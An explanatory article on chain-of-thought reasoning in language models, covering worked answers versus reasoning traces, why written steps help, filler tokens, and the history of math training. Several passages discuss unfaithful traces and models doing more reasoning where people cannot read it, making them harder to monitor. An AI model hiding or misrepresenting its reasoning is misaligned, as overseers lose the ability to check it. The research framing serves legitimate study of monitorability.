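# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: worked answers and separate reasoning traces

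## What are the two ways a language model writes out its reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a question takes several steps to answer, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, a model can give the result immediately or write some of the steps first. Researchers use the term chain of thought (CoT) for these written steps and any other intermediate text the model writes before it commits to an answer.

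Chains of thought come in two forms. In a worked answer, the model writes its steps in the reply, before the result, as in a textbook solution. In the newer form, the model writes a reasoning trace in a marked-off part of its output, called the reasoning channel, before it begins its final answer. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. Reasoning models are now the norm among the most capable models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

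### One token at a time

A model writes both forms the way it writes any text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After the software adds "all", the model computes new probabilities, and "the" becomes the most likely next token at 0.77.

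What a language model writes becomes part of its input for what it writes next. A model that replies to a question x with only an answer y draws y from p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the question. A model that writes steps s first draws s from p(s | x) and then y from p(y | x, s), so anything in the steps, right or wrong, can affect the answer.

Order matters for the same reason, because an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives two replies to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system answered "sugar cube" first and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning system went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The explanation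 in the sugar-cube reply is not a chain of thought, because the model had already given its answer.

Written steps are also only part of the computation. The network does a great deal of arithmetic for every token, and none of it shows up as words. The share of reasoning that is written out can change too. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) describes a model that does more of its reasoning where people cannot read it.

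### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right token more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently. It will often answer a question, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions.

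In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies and train the base model to predict those replies token by token. The model learns the form of the replies as well as their content, so if they include intermediate steps, the model will tend to write out its steps too.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts instead of someone else's. The model writes a reply, the reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score may be based on which of two replies people preferred, or on an automatic check of the result. The second method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs problems with a clear right answer. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and eats them all. A program can score the reply by checking whether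 it ends in 48.

Very roughly, worked answers owe most to imitation of written solutions, and reasoning traces owe most to verifiable rewards.

### One sum, three replies

Suppose a shop sells pens at 3 for 4 dollars, and someone asks a model what 18 pens cost. (The replies here are made up for illustration.) The model might give the bare number:

> 24 dollars.

It might write a worked answer:

> The shop sells pens in threes, so 18 pens make 18 ÷ 3 = 6 sets. Each set costs 4 dollars, so the total is 6 × 4 = 24 dollars.

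Or it might write a reasoning trace, and then a short final answer:

> *Trace:* 18 pens, 4 dollars, so 18 × 4 = 72. Wait, 4 dollars buys three pens, not one. 18 / 3 = 6 sets. 6 × 4 = 24. Check: 72 would be the price of 18 sets, and we want a third of that. 72 / 3 = 24. Good.
>
> *Final answer:* The pens cost 24 dollars.

The false start is typical of real traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the best-known reasoning models, reproduces part of a trace about an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and began again from the original equation. More generally, according to *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary model prompted for its steps usually reasons forward along a single path,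 while a reasoning model's trace returns to earlier steps, revises them and tries alternatives.

### Four differences

The most obvious difference is that a worked answer is part of the reply, while a trace comes before the reply in a separate container. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes a format for Claude models in which one or more "thinking" blocks come first, followed by "text" blocks. When the model uses tools, such as web search, more of the trace can appear between tool calls.

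The two forms also differ in what training rewarded, and this is probably the most important difference. For worked answers, fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the steps in the examples, and when people compare two replies, they judge the steps as well as the result. By contrast, DeepSeek did not reward the content of the reasoning traces when it trained its first experimental model, R1-Zero. The model earned one reward for a correct final result and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags.

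Few developers leave the trace that free. For the finished R1, DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final answer alone, "minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process", but it judged harmlessness on both the trace and the answer, and added a reward for sticking to one language. Anthropic also put few constraints on the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a thinking mode. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company left the trace out of the training that gives Claude's answers their personality, to give the model as much leeway as possible. As a result, the trace had a more detached tone and contained some "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts along the way".

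The two forms also differ in their intended reader. A worked answer is written for the person who asked, while a trace serves mainly as input to the model's own final answer, and developers may not want anyone else to see it. In its format guide for the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI (2025) reserves a "final" channel for users and an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought. OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis channel, because it did not train the trace to the same safety standards. Anthropic goes further and never returns Claude's raw trace, only a summary or an empty block.

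The last difference, and the least strict, is that traces tend to be much longer than worked answers. Ariel and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary model, asked to go step by step, wrote 218 tokens to answer a school question about dividing 10 by two thirds. DeepSeek reports traces of hundreds to thousands of tokens for R1-Zero, and during training it allowed each attempt up to 32,768 tokens, later doubling the limit. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a study of 12 reasoning models, likewise describes traces of typically thousands of tokens. But an easy question can get a very short trace. In OpenAI's example for "What is 2 + 2?", the trace restates the question and notes that it is simple arithmetic before moving on to the answer.

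### One network writes both

A single model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Anthropic emphasized this when it launched its thinking mode, which it described as "the very same model" with more time and effort to spend.

Markers in the text separate the reasoning trace from the final answer. In OpenAI's format, the model first writes a special token that announces a channel, followed by the name "analysis". It writes its trace and closes it with an end token. It then opens a new message, names the channel "final", writes the answer and finishes with a stop token. The model learned this pattern in training and predicts the markers the same way it predicts words. A separate program, the parser, sorts the text by its markers so that an application can show one part and hide the other. The network itself doesn't change between the two parts, and the trace is part of the earlier text it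 uses to write the answer.

Models learn to keep their reasoning separate from the answer, but this separation sometimes fails. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal tags in its visible reply when they turn its thinking off. Turning off reasoning also doesn't reliably stop a model from writing steps, which can appear in the answer instead. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a flagship commercial model, with its reasoning mode off and asked only for final answers. It still wrote more than 16 tokens on 76% of grade-school mathematics questions. They had another model examine 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers, sampled from across their tests, and it found a reasoning step in every one.

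Models that never had a separate channel behave similarly. The open models in that study still answered at length a third of the time when told never to show any working. To get a bare answer reliably, the researchers had to write the start of the reply themselves and cut the model off a few words later.

A single reply can also contain both forms. Anthropic's own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the trace gives the name of Euclid's algorithm, three lines of division, and the result, 21. The final answer then starts again with a heading, the name of the method and an account of how it works, so it is a worked answer written after the trace had already reached the result. Xiong and colleagues allow for this in their notation, which writes a reasoning model's output as (T, G, y), where T is the trace, G is an optional explanation in the answer stage,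 and y is the answer itself. Since G comes before y, it could in principle still change the result, so the explanation a user sees may only report what the trace concluded, or it may help determine the answer.

### Three questions about any written reasoning

People often confuse three questions about written reasoning: whether writing the steps improves the answer, whether a reader can follow the steps (legibility), and whether the steps reflect what actually determined the answer (faithfulness). Answering yes to one settles very little about the others.

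A reasoning trace can be useful without being easy to read. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, the traces became more readable but performance dropped slightly.

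Legible but unfaithful reasoning is harder to spot because the text looks fine. In the pens example, a model that had met this very problem in pretraining might have been bound to answer 24 from the start. It could still write out a neat division into six sets, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the text. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a short explainer from a Canadian AI institute, compares traces to what a tutor might say to a student, and warns that this reasonable tone is no evidence about the underlying computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the gap by comparing how important a step appears with how much it changes the model's chance of reaching a particular answer.

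A correct answer also doesn't show that the steps leading to it are correct. In the pens problem, two mistakes could cancel out and still give 24. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes this point about reasoning models, whose traces can help them reach a correct answer without being valid derivations of it. Validity is also different from faithfulness, because a model can write a sound proof but have reached its answer another way.

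Reading a trace is not enough to tell whether it is faithful, so researchers test this by experiment, for instance by planting a clue in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic was already cautious about faithfulness when it first showed Claude's traces in February 2025, because its results up to then suggested that models very often base decisions on factors that never appear in their traces.

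## Why does writing out steps help a model, and how much does it still need to?

Writing out steps gives a model no new facts about the question. When it is asked to price 18 pens, everything it needs is in the prompt before it starts writing. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) point out in *Why think step by step?* that human reasoning is puzzling in the same way, because people reach better conclusions by thinking a problem through even though doing so brings in no data from the world.

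Researchers have two main explanations for why writing out steps helps language models. One is that the network's architecture limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it has to produce a token. The other is that the training text connects neighbouring facts but not distant ones. Both explanations probably often apply to the same question.

### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to add information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then transforms the result with a further calculation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Small research models have a few layers, and very large models can have a hundred or more.

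A language model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. A longer prompt gives it more vectors to process, but each layer processes them in parallel, so the computation doesn't get deeper. An operation that needs the result of another generally has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can do in sequence to produce each token.

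Writing out steps gets around this limit. Information only moves up through the layers, so a result computed in layer 50 is available to later tokens only from layer 51 onwards. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token goes back in at the bottom and every layer can use it. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens of working can run through a chain of about 6,000 layers instead of 60.

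Real networks do seem to run into the limit. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how models reason internally, including work on two-step questions such as "What is the climate of France's capital?" To answer immediately, a network has to find Paris in its early layers and look up the climate in later ones. In one study the survey covers, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that many wrong answers came from finding the middle item too late. They could correct some of these errors by copying the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest. Writing the word "Paris" has much the same effect, without anyone having to intervene inside the network.

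Pan and colleagues also describe "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that retrieve the last result the model wrote. In a counting task, for example, such a head retrieves "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5". The text then works as a memory that the model reads and updates at every step.

### Five cups and a ball

Suppose five cups stand in a row, in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 2, and finally 2 and 3. Where is the ball?

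A model that writes the position after each swap has an easy job:

> Start at 2. Swap 2 and 5: ball at 5. Swap 1 and 3: still 5. Swap 4 and 5: ball at 4. Swap 2 and 3: still 4. Swap 1 and 4: ball at 1. Swap 3 and 5: still 1. Swap 1 and 2: ball at 2. Swap 2 and 3: ball at 3.

Each step needs only the last position and the next swap, so the thousandth swap would be no harder than the first. But a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get through a thousand swaps without an error only about 37% of the time.

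A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this within its layers. The obvious method is to follow the ball, using at least one layer for each swap. A model with 60 layers can follow at most 60 swaps this way.

A cleverer method combines the swaps before locating the ball. Any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five cups, which the network can work out without using the ball's position. It can therefore combine the first and second swaps, the third and fourth, and so on, all at the same time. It then combines the results in pairs, round after round, until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty.

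So a deep network could in principle track a very long shuffle without writing anything. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed, so any network that works this way can't track shuffles beyond some length.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, partly answers whether an even cleverer method could use the same number of rounds for a shuffle of any length.

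According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in a single token can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length, using components that can take a majority vote over many inputs. The number of components can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that the number of digits used to store each value in the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

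In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that composing rearrangements of five objects, as the cup shuffle does, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If so, no fixed transformer can answer the five-cup question at once for every length of shuffle, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Pfau and colleagues also list graph connectivity (whether a path joins two points in a network) as out of reach, a claim that rests on a similar unproved assumption.

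Whether this task needs serial steps depends on the number of cups. With two cups, the ball ends where it started if the number of swaps is even, and a transformer can count swaps in parallel. This is the parity problem, which is in TC⁰, so Pan and colleagues are mistaken to give it as an example of an inherently serial task. Shortcuts also exist for three and four cups, but not for five or more.

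Writing out steps lets a transformer solve more kinds of problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cups problem and any other that can be solved by reading through the input with a fixed amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume the same limited precision and a small change to how standard transformers rescale their vectors.

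*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied two school mathematics tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly for problems of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. A transformer of constant size can solve these problems at every length if it writes out its steps.

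Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. Without steps, such a transformer is weaker still and can't count well enough to compute parity. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, including composing permutations, and found that steps raised accuracy sharply, especially in the networks with the fewest layers.

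When these theorems place a problem within a model's reach, they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The theorems that place a problem out of reach concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to predict how many swaps a particular model can handle before it fails. But if the conjecture holds, they do show that a model needs written steps to solve some problems once the input is long enough.

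### Facts that never appear together

Finding the climate of France's capital takes only two lookups, and a modern network has more than enough layers for both. Prystawski and colleagues look to the training text to explain why writing "Paris" would still help. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions the climate of Paris. A model trained on both pages sees many examples of each link but almost none that connect France directly to the climate of its capital.

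In the language of probability, suppose a model has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If B carries all the influence that A has on C, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Say B is true 90% of the time when A is, and C is true 80% of the time when B is and 10% of the time when it isn't. Given A, the probability of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that jumps straight from A to C has no experience to go on and may give something like 0.5. A model that first writes a value for B and then predicts C uses two probabilities it knows well, and over many attempts its average comes out near 0.73.

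Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables in a chain, where the model is trained only on adjacent pairs. They assumed a training objective that also pulls the model's predictions partway towards equal probabilities. For two variables that never appeared together in training, the model that best meets this objective gives every value the same probability when it predicts one directly from the other. Predicting through the intermediate variables always gives a smaller error, though some remains because the pull affects each link.

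They then tested the idea on transformers trained from scratch. They generated networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others, and kept the ten networks with the strongest links between distant variables. For each network, they wrote out a million training samples as lines like "X42=1". They mainly varied which variables appeared together. In the local condition, each sample covered a small neighbourhood of the network. For comparison, they also trained models on samples without this structure, including some with all the variables at once. In every network, they chose 25 strongly related pairs and never put both variables of a pair in the same sample.

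They asked the trained models about those pairs in three ways: directly, after filling in the ideal intermediate variables, and after letting the model write its own. Steps improved the estimates only when the training data was local. In that case, the model's own steps worked about as well as the ideal ones. Local training with steps also took much less data than training on every variable at once.

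The experiment used small models and artificial data, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit in a commercial model comes from locality. But it does explain why steps help on questions well within the depth limit, which the limit itself can't explain. It also fits what Pan and colleagues report about one older model family, Llama 2, which reliably recalled the middle item of a two-link question but often failed to use it for the second link.

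### Dots instead of words

Steps might also help simply because they add tokens. Each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another column of vectors to compute with. To separate this effect from that of the steps' content, researchers replace the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The model still gets the extra computation, but the text contains no intermediate results.

Pfau and colleagues note that in early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 (2023) and GPT-3.5 (2022) did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests than when they answered immediately. So the researchers built tasks that ought to suit filler and trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million weights on them.

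In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. Checking every triple takes a lot of work, but the checks can be done in parallel because none depends on the result of another.

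With filler, the small model reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM. Without it, accuracy stayed low, even though Pfau and colleagues trained the no-filler models for five times as many steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items, the longest length they compared. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, the model reached 94% with filler and failed without it.

Pfau and colleagues describe how a model can use the dots to do this work without writing out the intermediate results. It can store the sum of one pair in each dot's vector. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether some third item completes the pair, and at the final token it can determine whether any of these checks succeeded.

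The model did not easily learn to use the dots. It learned when its training mixed dotted examples with worked ones whose steps were independent of one another. When the worked examples were more like human reasoning, with later steps building on earlier ones, the skill did not transfer to the dots.

Dots also can't do everything that words can, because they add width but no depth. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The extra computation is enough for 3SUM. But if the conjecture holds, the content of the steps is essential for the five cups, because each written position is an input to the next.

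More recent models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer competition mathematics problems with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. Greenblatt found the effect in models as old as Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. But it may apply only to the arithmetic in the problems, and filler can also lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated sums fell from 53% to 32% with counting numbers as filler, but rose to 68% when the sum was repeated.

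*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines what happens inside two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they read filler dots. When the researchers moved the stored vectors at the filler positions from one example to another, the answers changed to match, so the models' answers depended on the computation at those positions. The researchers could also decode the hidden intermediate values with 82% to 94% accuracy. The tasks split cleanly into parts, which probably matters, since Greenblatt had found no measurable benefit from filler for DeepSeek V3 on sums.

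### How much a model can now do without writing

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing out steps, and it has grown quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published new measurements of this capability alongside *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved contest problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take at most about 6 minutes.

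The minutes measure how difficult a problem is for a person, not how long the model takes, and they are usually estimated rather than timed. In Greenblatt's study, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how many minutes a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination would need for each of 907 problems. Greenblatt then had models answer without writing out steps and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as the estimated time increased. A model's time horizon is the estimated time at which its curve crosses 50%.

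When each problem was repeated five times, Claude Opus 4.5 got about half of the three-to-four-minute problems right. One of them asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The model gave the correct answer, 105, without writing out any steps.

A horizon is easier to measure for a weak model than for a strong one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 LessWrong post, covers 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and puzzles. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests had too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. The curve for short-answer tasks gave a horizon of two and a half hours, which the researchers didn't believe. They added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes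 to an hour.

A commenter objected that the result depended on the assumption, and the researchers agreed that they needed longer tasks. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The choice of a 50% success rate also makes a large difference. On the curve that gave 19 minutes, Astra succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half.

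This doesn't contradict the depth limit, because the time a person takes on a task is a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. A student may spend most of 40 minutes trying approaches that fail, or rederiving a formula that a model can recall at once. Astra's scores also varied widely by task. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without error, but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which the player fills a grid to satisfy arithmetic clues. People solve many of these puzzles in minutes, but usually by placing a number, seeing what follows and sometimes backing up, which is hard to do in one pass.

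Astra, too, still benefits from filler. Counting to 500 in the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 90%. It made little difference to most other tasks in that test, and a short filler lowered the score on one set of strategic questions by 14 points.

Written steps still matter for the hardest problems, but models can now do much more without them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

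### Looping through the same layers

A developer can also give a model more serial depth directly. Adding layers does this but makes the network larger. A looped transformer instead uses the same layers several times, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. It chooses a token only after the last pass. A block of 20 layers that runs five times has a depth of 100 layers with the weights of 20, although it takes about as much computation as a full 100-layer network.

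In the cups example, each pass could handle one swap and supply the ball's new position to the next. Like the written line "ball at 5", the loop takes a result from the top of the stack and makes it available at the bottom. It can also carry more information than a written token, which is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits. The looped vectors contain thousands of numbers for every token in the input.

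Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved that a looped transformer can simulate a chain of thought, using about one pass for each step. The number of passes has to grow with the problem, though. If the designer fixes it in advance, the network again has a fixed depth, and the TC⁰ limit applies. If it can grow, the pairing method lets the looped transformer handle a million cup swaps in only about twenty rounds.

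Looping produces no text, so the ball's position after each swap exists only as a pattern in the vectors. An observer would have to decode the network's internal states to find it, as researchers did with the dots.

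## How did training on mathematics teach models to write worked answers?

Given a word problem, early language models usually replied with a number and seldom wrote out the steps. Training on mathematics changed this because textbooks, exam guides and homework sites put the working before the answer, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to do the same. From 2017 onwards, researchers deliberately collected worked solutions, found prompts that got models to write out the steps, and then trained chatbots to do so without a special prompt.

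### The loss over a solution

Take a training example made of a question x, its steps s and its answer y. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for this example is

L = −log p(s | x) − log p(y | x, s).

The first term is large when the model gives the steps a low probability, and the second when it gives the answer a low probability after those steps. Each term is a sum over tokens because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

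Nothing in the formula measures whether the steps helped. The model learns to write them first because they come first in the text. Suppose that 90% of the replies to questions like the pens problem open with a step, and 10% open with a bare number. If the model gives probability q to opening with a step, its average loss at that point is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.9. Software that always picks the likeliest token will then open every reply with a step. If only 40% of the training replies opened that way, the same software would never produce steps, although the model would have learned how to write them.

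The steps also make up most of the loss because they are longer than the answer. Suppose a solution has 30 tokens of working, which the model predicts with probability 0.8 each, and one token of answer, which it predicts with probability 0.95. The working then accounts for more than 99% of the loss, so training mostly teaches the model to produce text that reads like a solution.

In a small experiment, a model learned the procedure for solving arithmetic problems before it could do the individual sums reliably. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a network of 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 arithmetic problems, each with steps in Indonesian that followed a left-to-right method from Indonesian schools. They used only next-token prediction, with no reward for correct answers. While the model's accuracy was still below 10%, its steps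 already depended on one another in the right way, but many of the sums within them were wrong. Accuracy then rose to about 60% as those sums improved, and ended above 80% on problems the model had not seen.

### Adding up the possible chains

A trained model can write many different solutions to the same question. The probability that it ends with a given answer is a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(s | x) p(y | x, s).

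The sum runs over every possible chain of steps s, including the empty one, where the model answers without writing any steps. Suppose that in 60% of its attempts at the pens problem a model first divides 18 by 3, and then reaches the correct answer of 24 dollars in 98% of those attempts. In another 30% it first multiplies 18 by 4 and never reaches the correct answer. In the remaining 10% it writes no steps and guesses correctly 40% of the time. Its overall chance of a correct answer is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 63%.

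A model can therefore fail by putting too much probability on bad chains or by writing a good chain and still drawing the wrong answer from it, and early models did both.

### Collecting solutions, 2017 to 2021

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations, called rationales. About a third came from practice material for exams such as the GMAT, and crowd workers wrote the rest. Each example ended with the letter of the correct option, so a model had to write its rationale before giving the answer.

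Three standard networks of the time (older designs than the transformer) that relied on imitation alone scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. The simplest often wrote little more than "Answer should be D". The researchers' own model could also carry out operations such as division while it wrote, and it scored 36.4%, mostly by solving problems that took one or two operations. They trained it using a sum much like the one above, taken over hidden programs that could have produced the rationale. They couldn't compute the full sum, so they searched for likely programs one step at a time, using the written rationale to keep the search manageable.

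Transformers at first did worse at mathematics when they wrote out their steps. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a full solution. They trained models on an equal mix of problems followed by "Final Answer:" and problems followed by "Full Solution:", so that either phrase could prompt the matching kind of reply. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9% of the problems right when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a full solution first.

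Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a "snowballing effect", in which a mistake in the early steps derails everything the model writes afterwards. This is the first kind of failure, too much probability on bad chains. But they also found the second kind. They gave a smaller GPT-2 nearly all of the correct solution, leaving out only the final answer, and it still got only about 40% right. (Not every solution made its answer obvious by then.)

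Training on worked solutions helped slightly, although having the model write a solution before answering did not. When both models gave only a final answer, the one trained on solutions as well as answers scored 6.9%, compared with 6.3% for the one trained on answers alone.

A few months later, written steps helped a larger model on easier problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school problems that were written by people and take two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The writers were told to explain their work as fully as possible but could use their own style. The researchers wanted prose rather than equations partly because they expected it to shed light on models' "internal monologues".

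They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family, computing the loss over all the tokens. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on worked answers and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. The model was four times the size of the largest GPT-2 and the problems were much simpler than the competition ones, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show whether model size or problem difficulty mattered more.

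In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results before the answer, in a "scratchpad" marked by opening and closing tags. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7, writes the 6, carries the 1, and then adds the tens. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, these models could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models trained without scratchpads failed completely at those lengths. The scratchpad also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%.

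The tags resemble the markers around a modern reasoning trace, but the model was trained purely to imitate scratchpads in which an algorithm had fixed every line in advance. The method also needed enough examples. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, a model that traced a program line by line to predict its output got 5% right, while one that predicted the output directly got 10%. With more traces to learn from, including traces of programs that the model had written itself, the scratchpad was more accurate than direct prediction.

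### Steps from a prompt

All of these methods changed the model's weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompt. They wrote eight example problems with worked answers by hand and put them before the question. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the final answers. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems each model solved.

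| Model | Bare answers in the prompt | Worked answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The small models copied the form of the examples and did worse, as GPT-2 had. Wei and colleagues described the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical. Very large models improved a great deal with the same eight examples. Eight examples are too little text to teach arithmetic, so these models must have learned most of the skill in earlier training.

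The researchers also tested whether the reasoning had to come before the answer. With LaMDA, a model with 137 billion weights, worked answers in the prompt raised accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy was 6.1% when the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, and 6.4% when dots replaced the reasoning.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples as well. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight examples with bare answers had raised MultiArith accuracy only to 33.8%.

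In ordinary text, a step-by-step solution is likely to follow a sentence like this, so the sentence makes a model more likely to write out steps. It also helped models work out dates and keep track of shuffled objects, but not answer common-sense questions, where accuracy on one test fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

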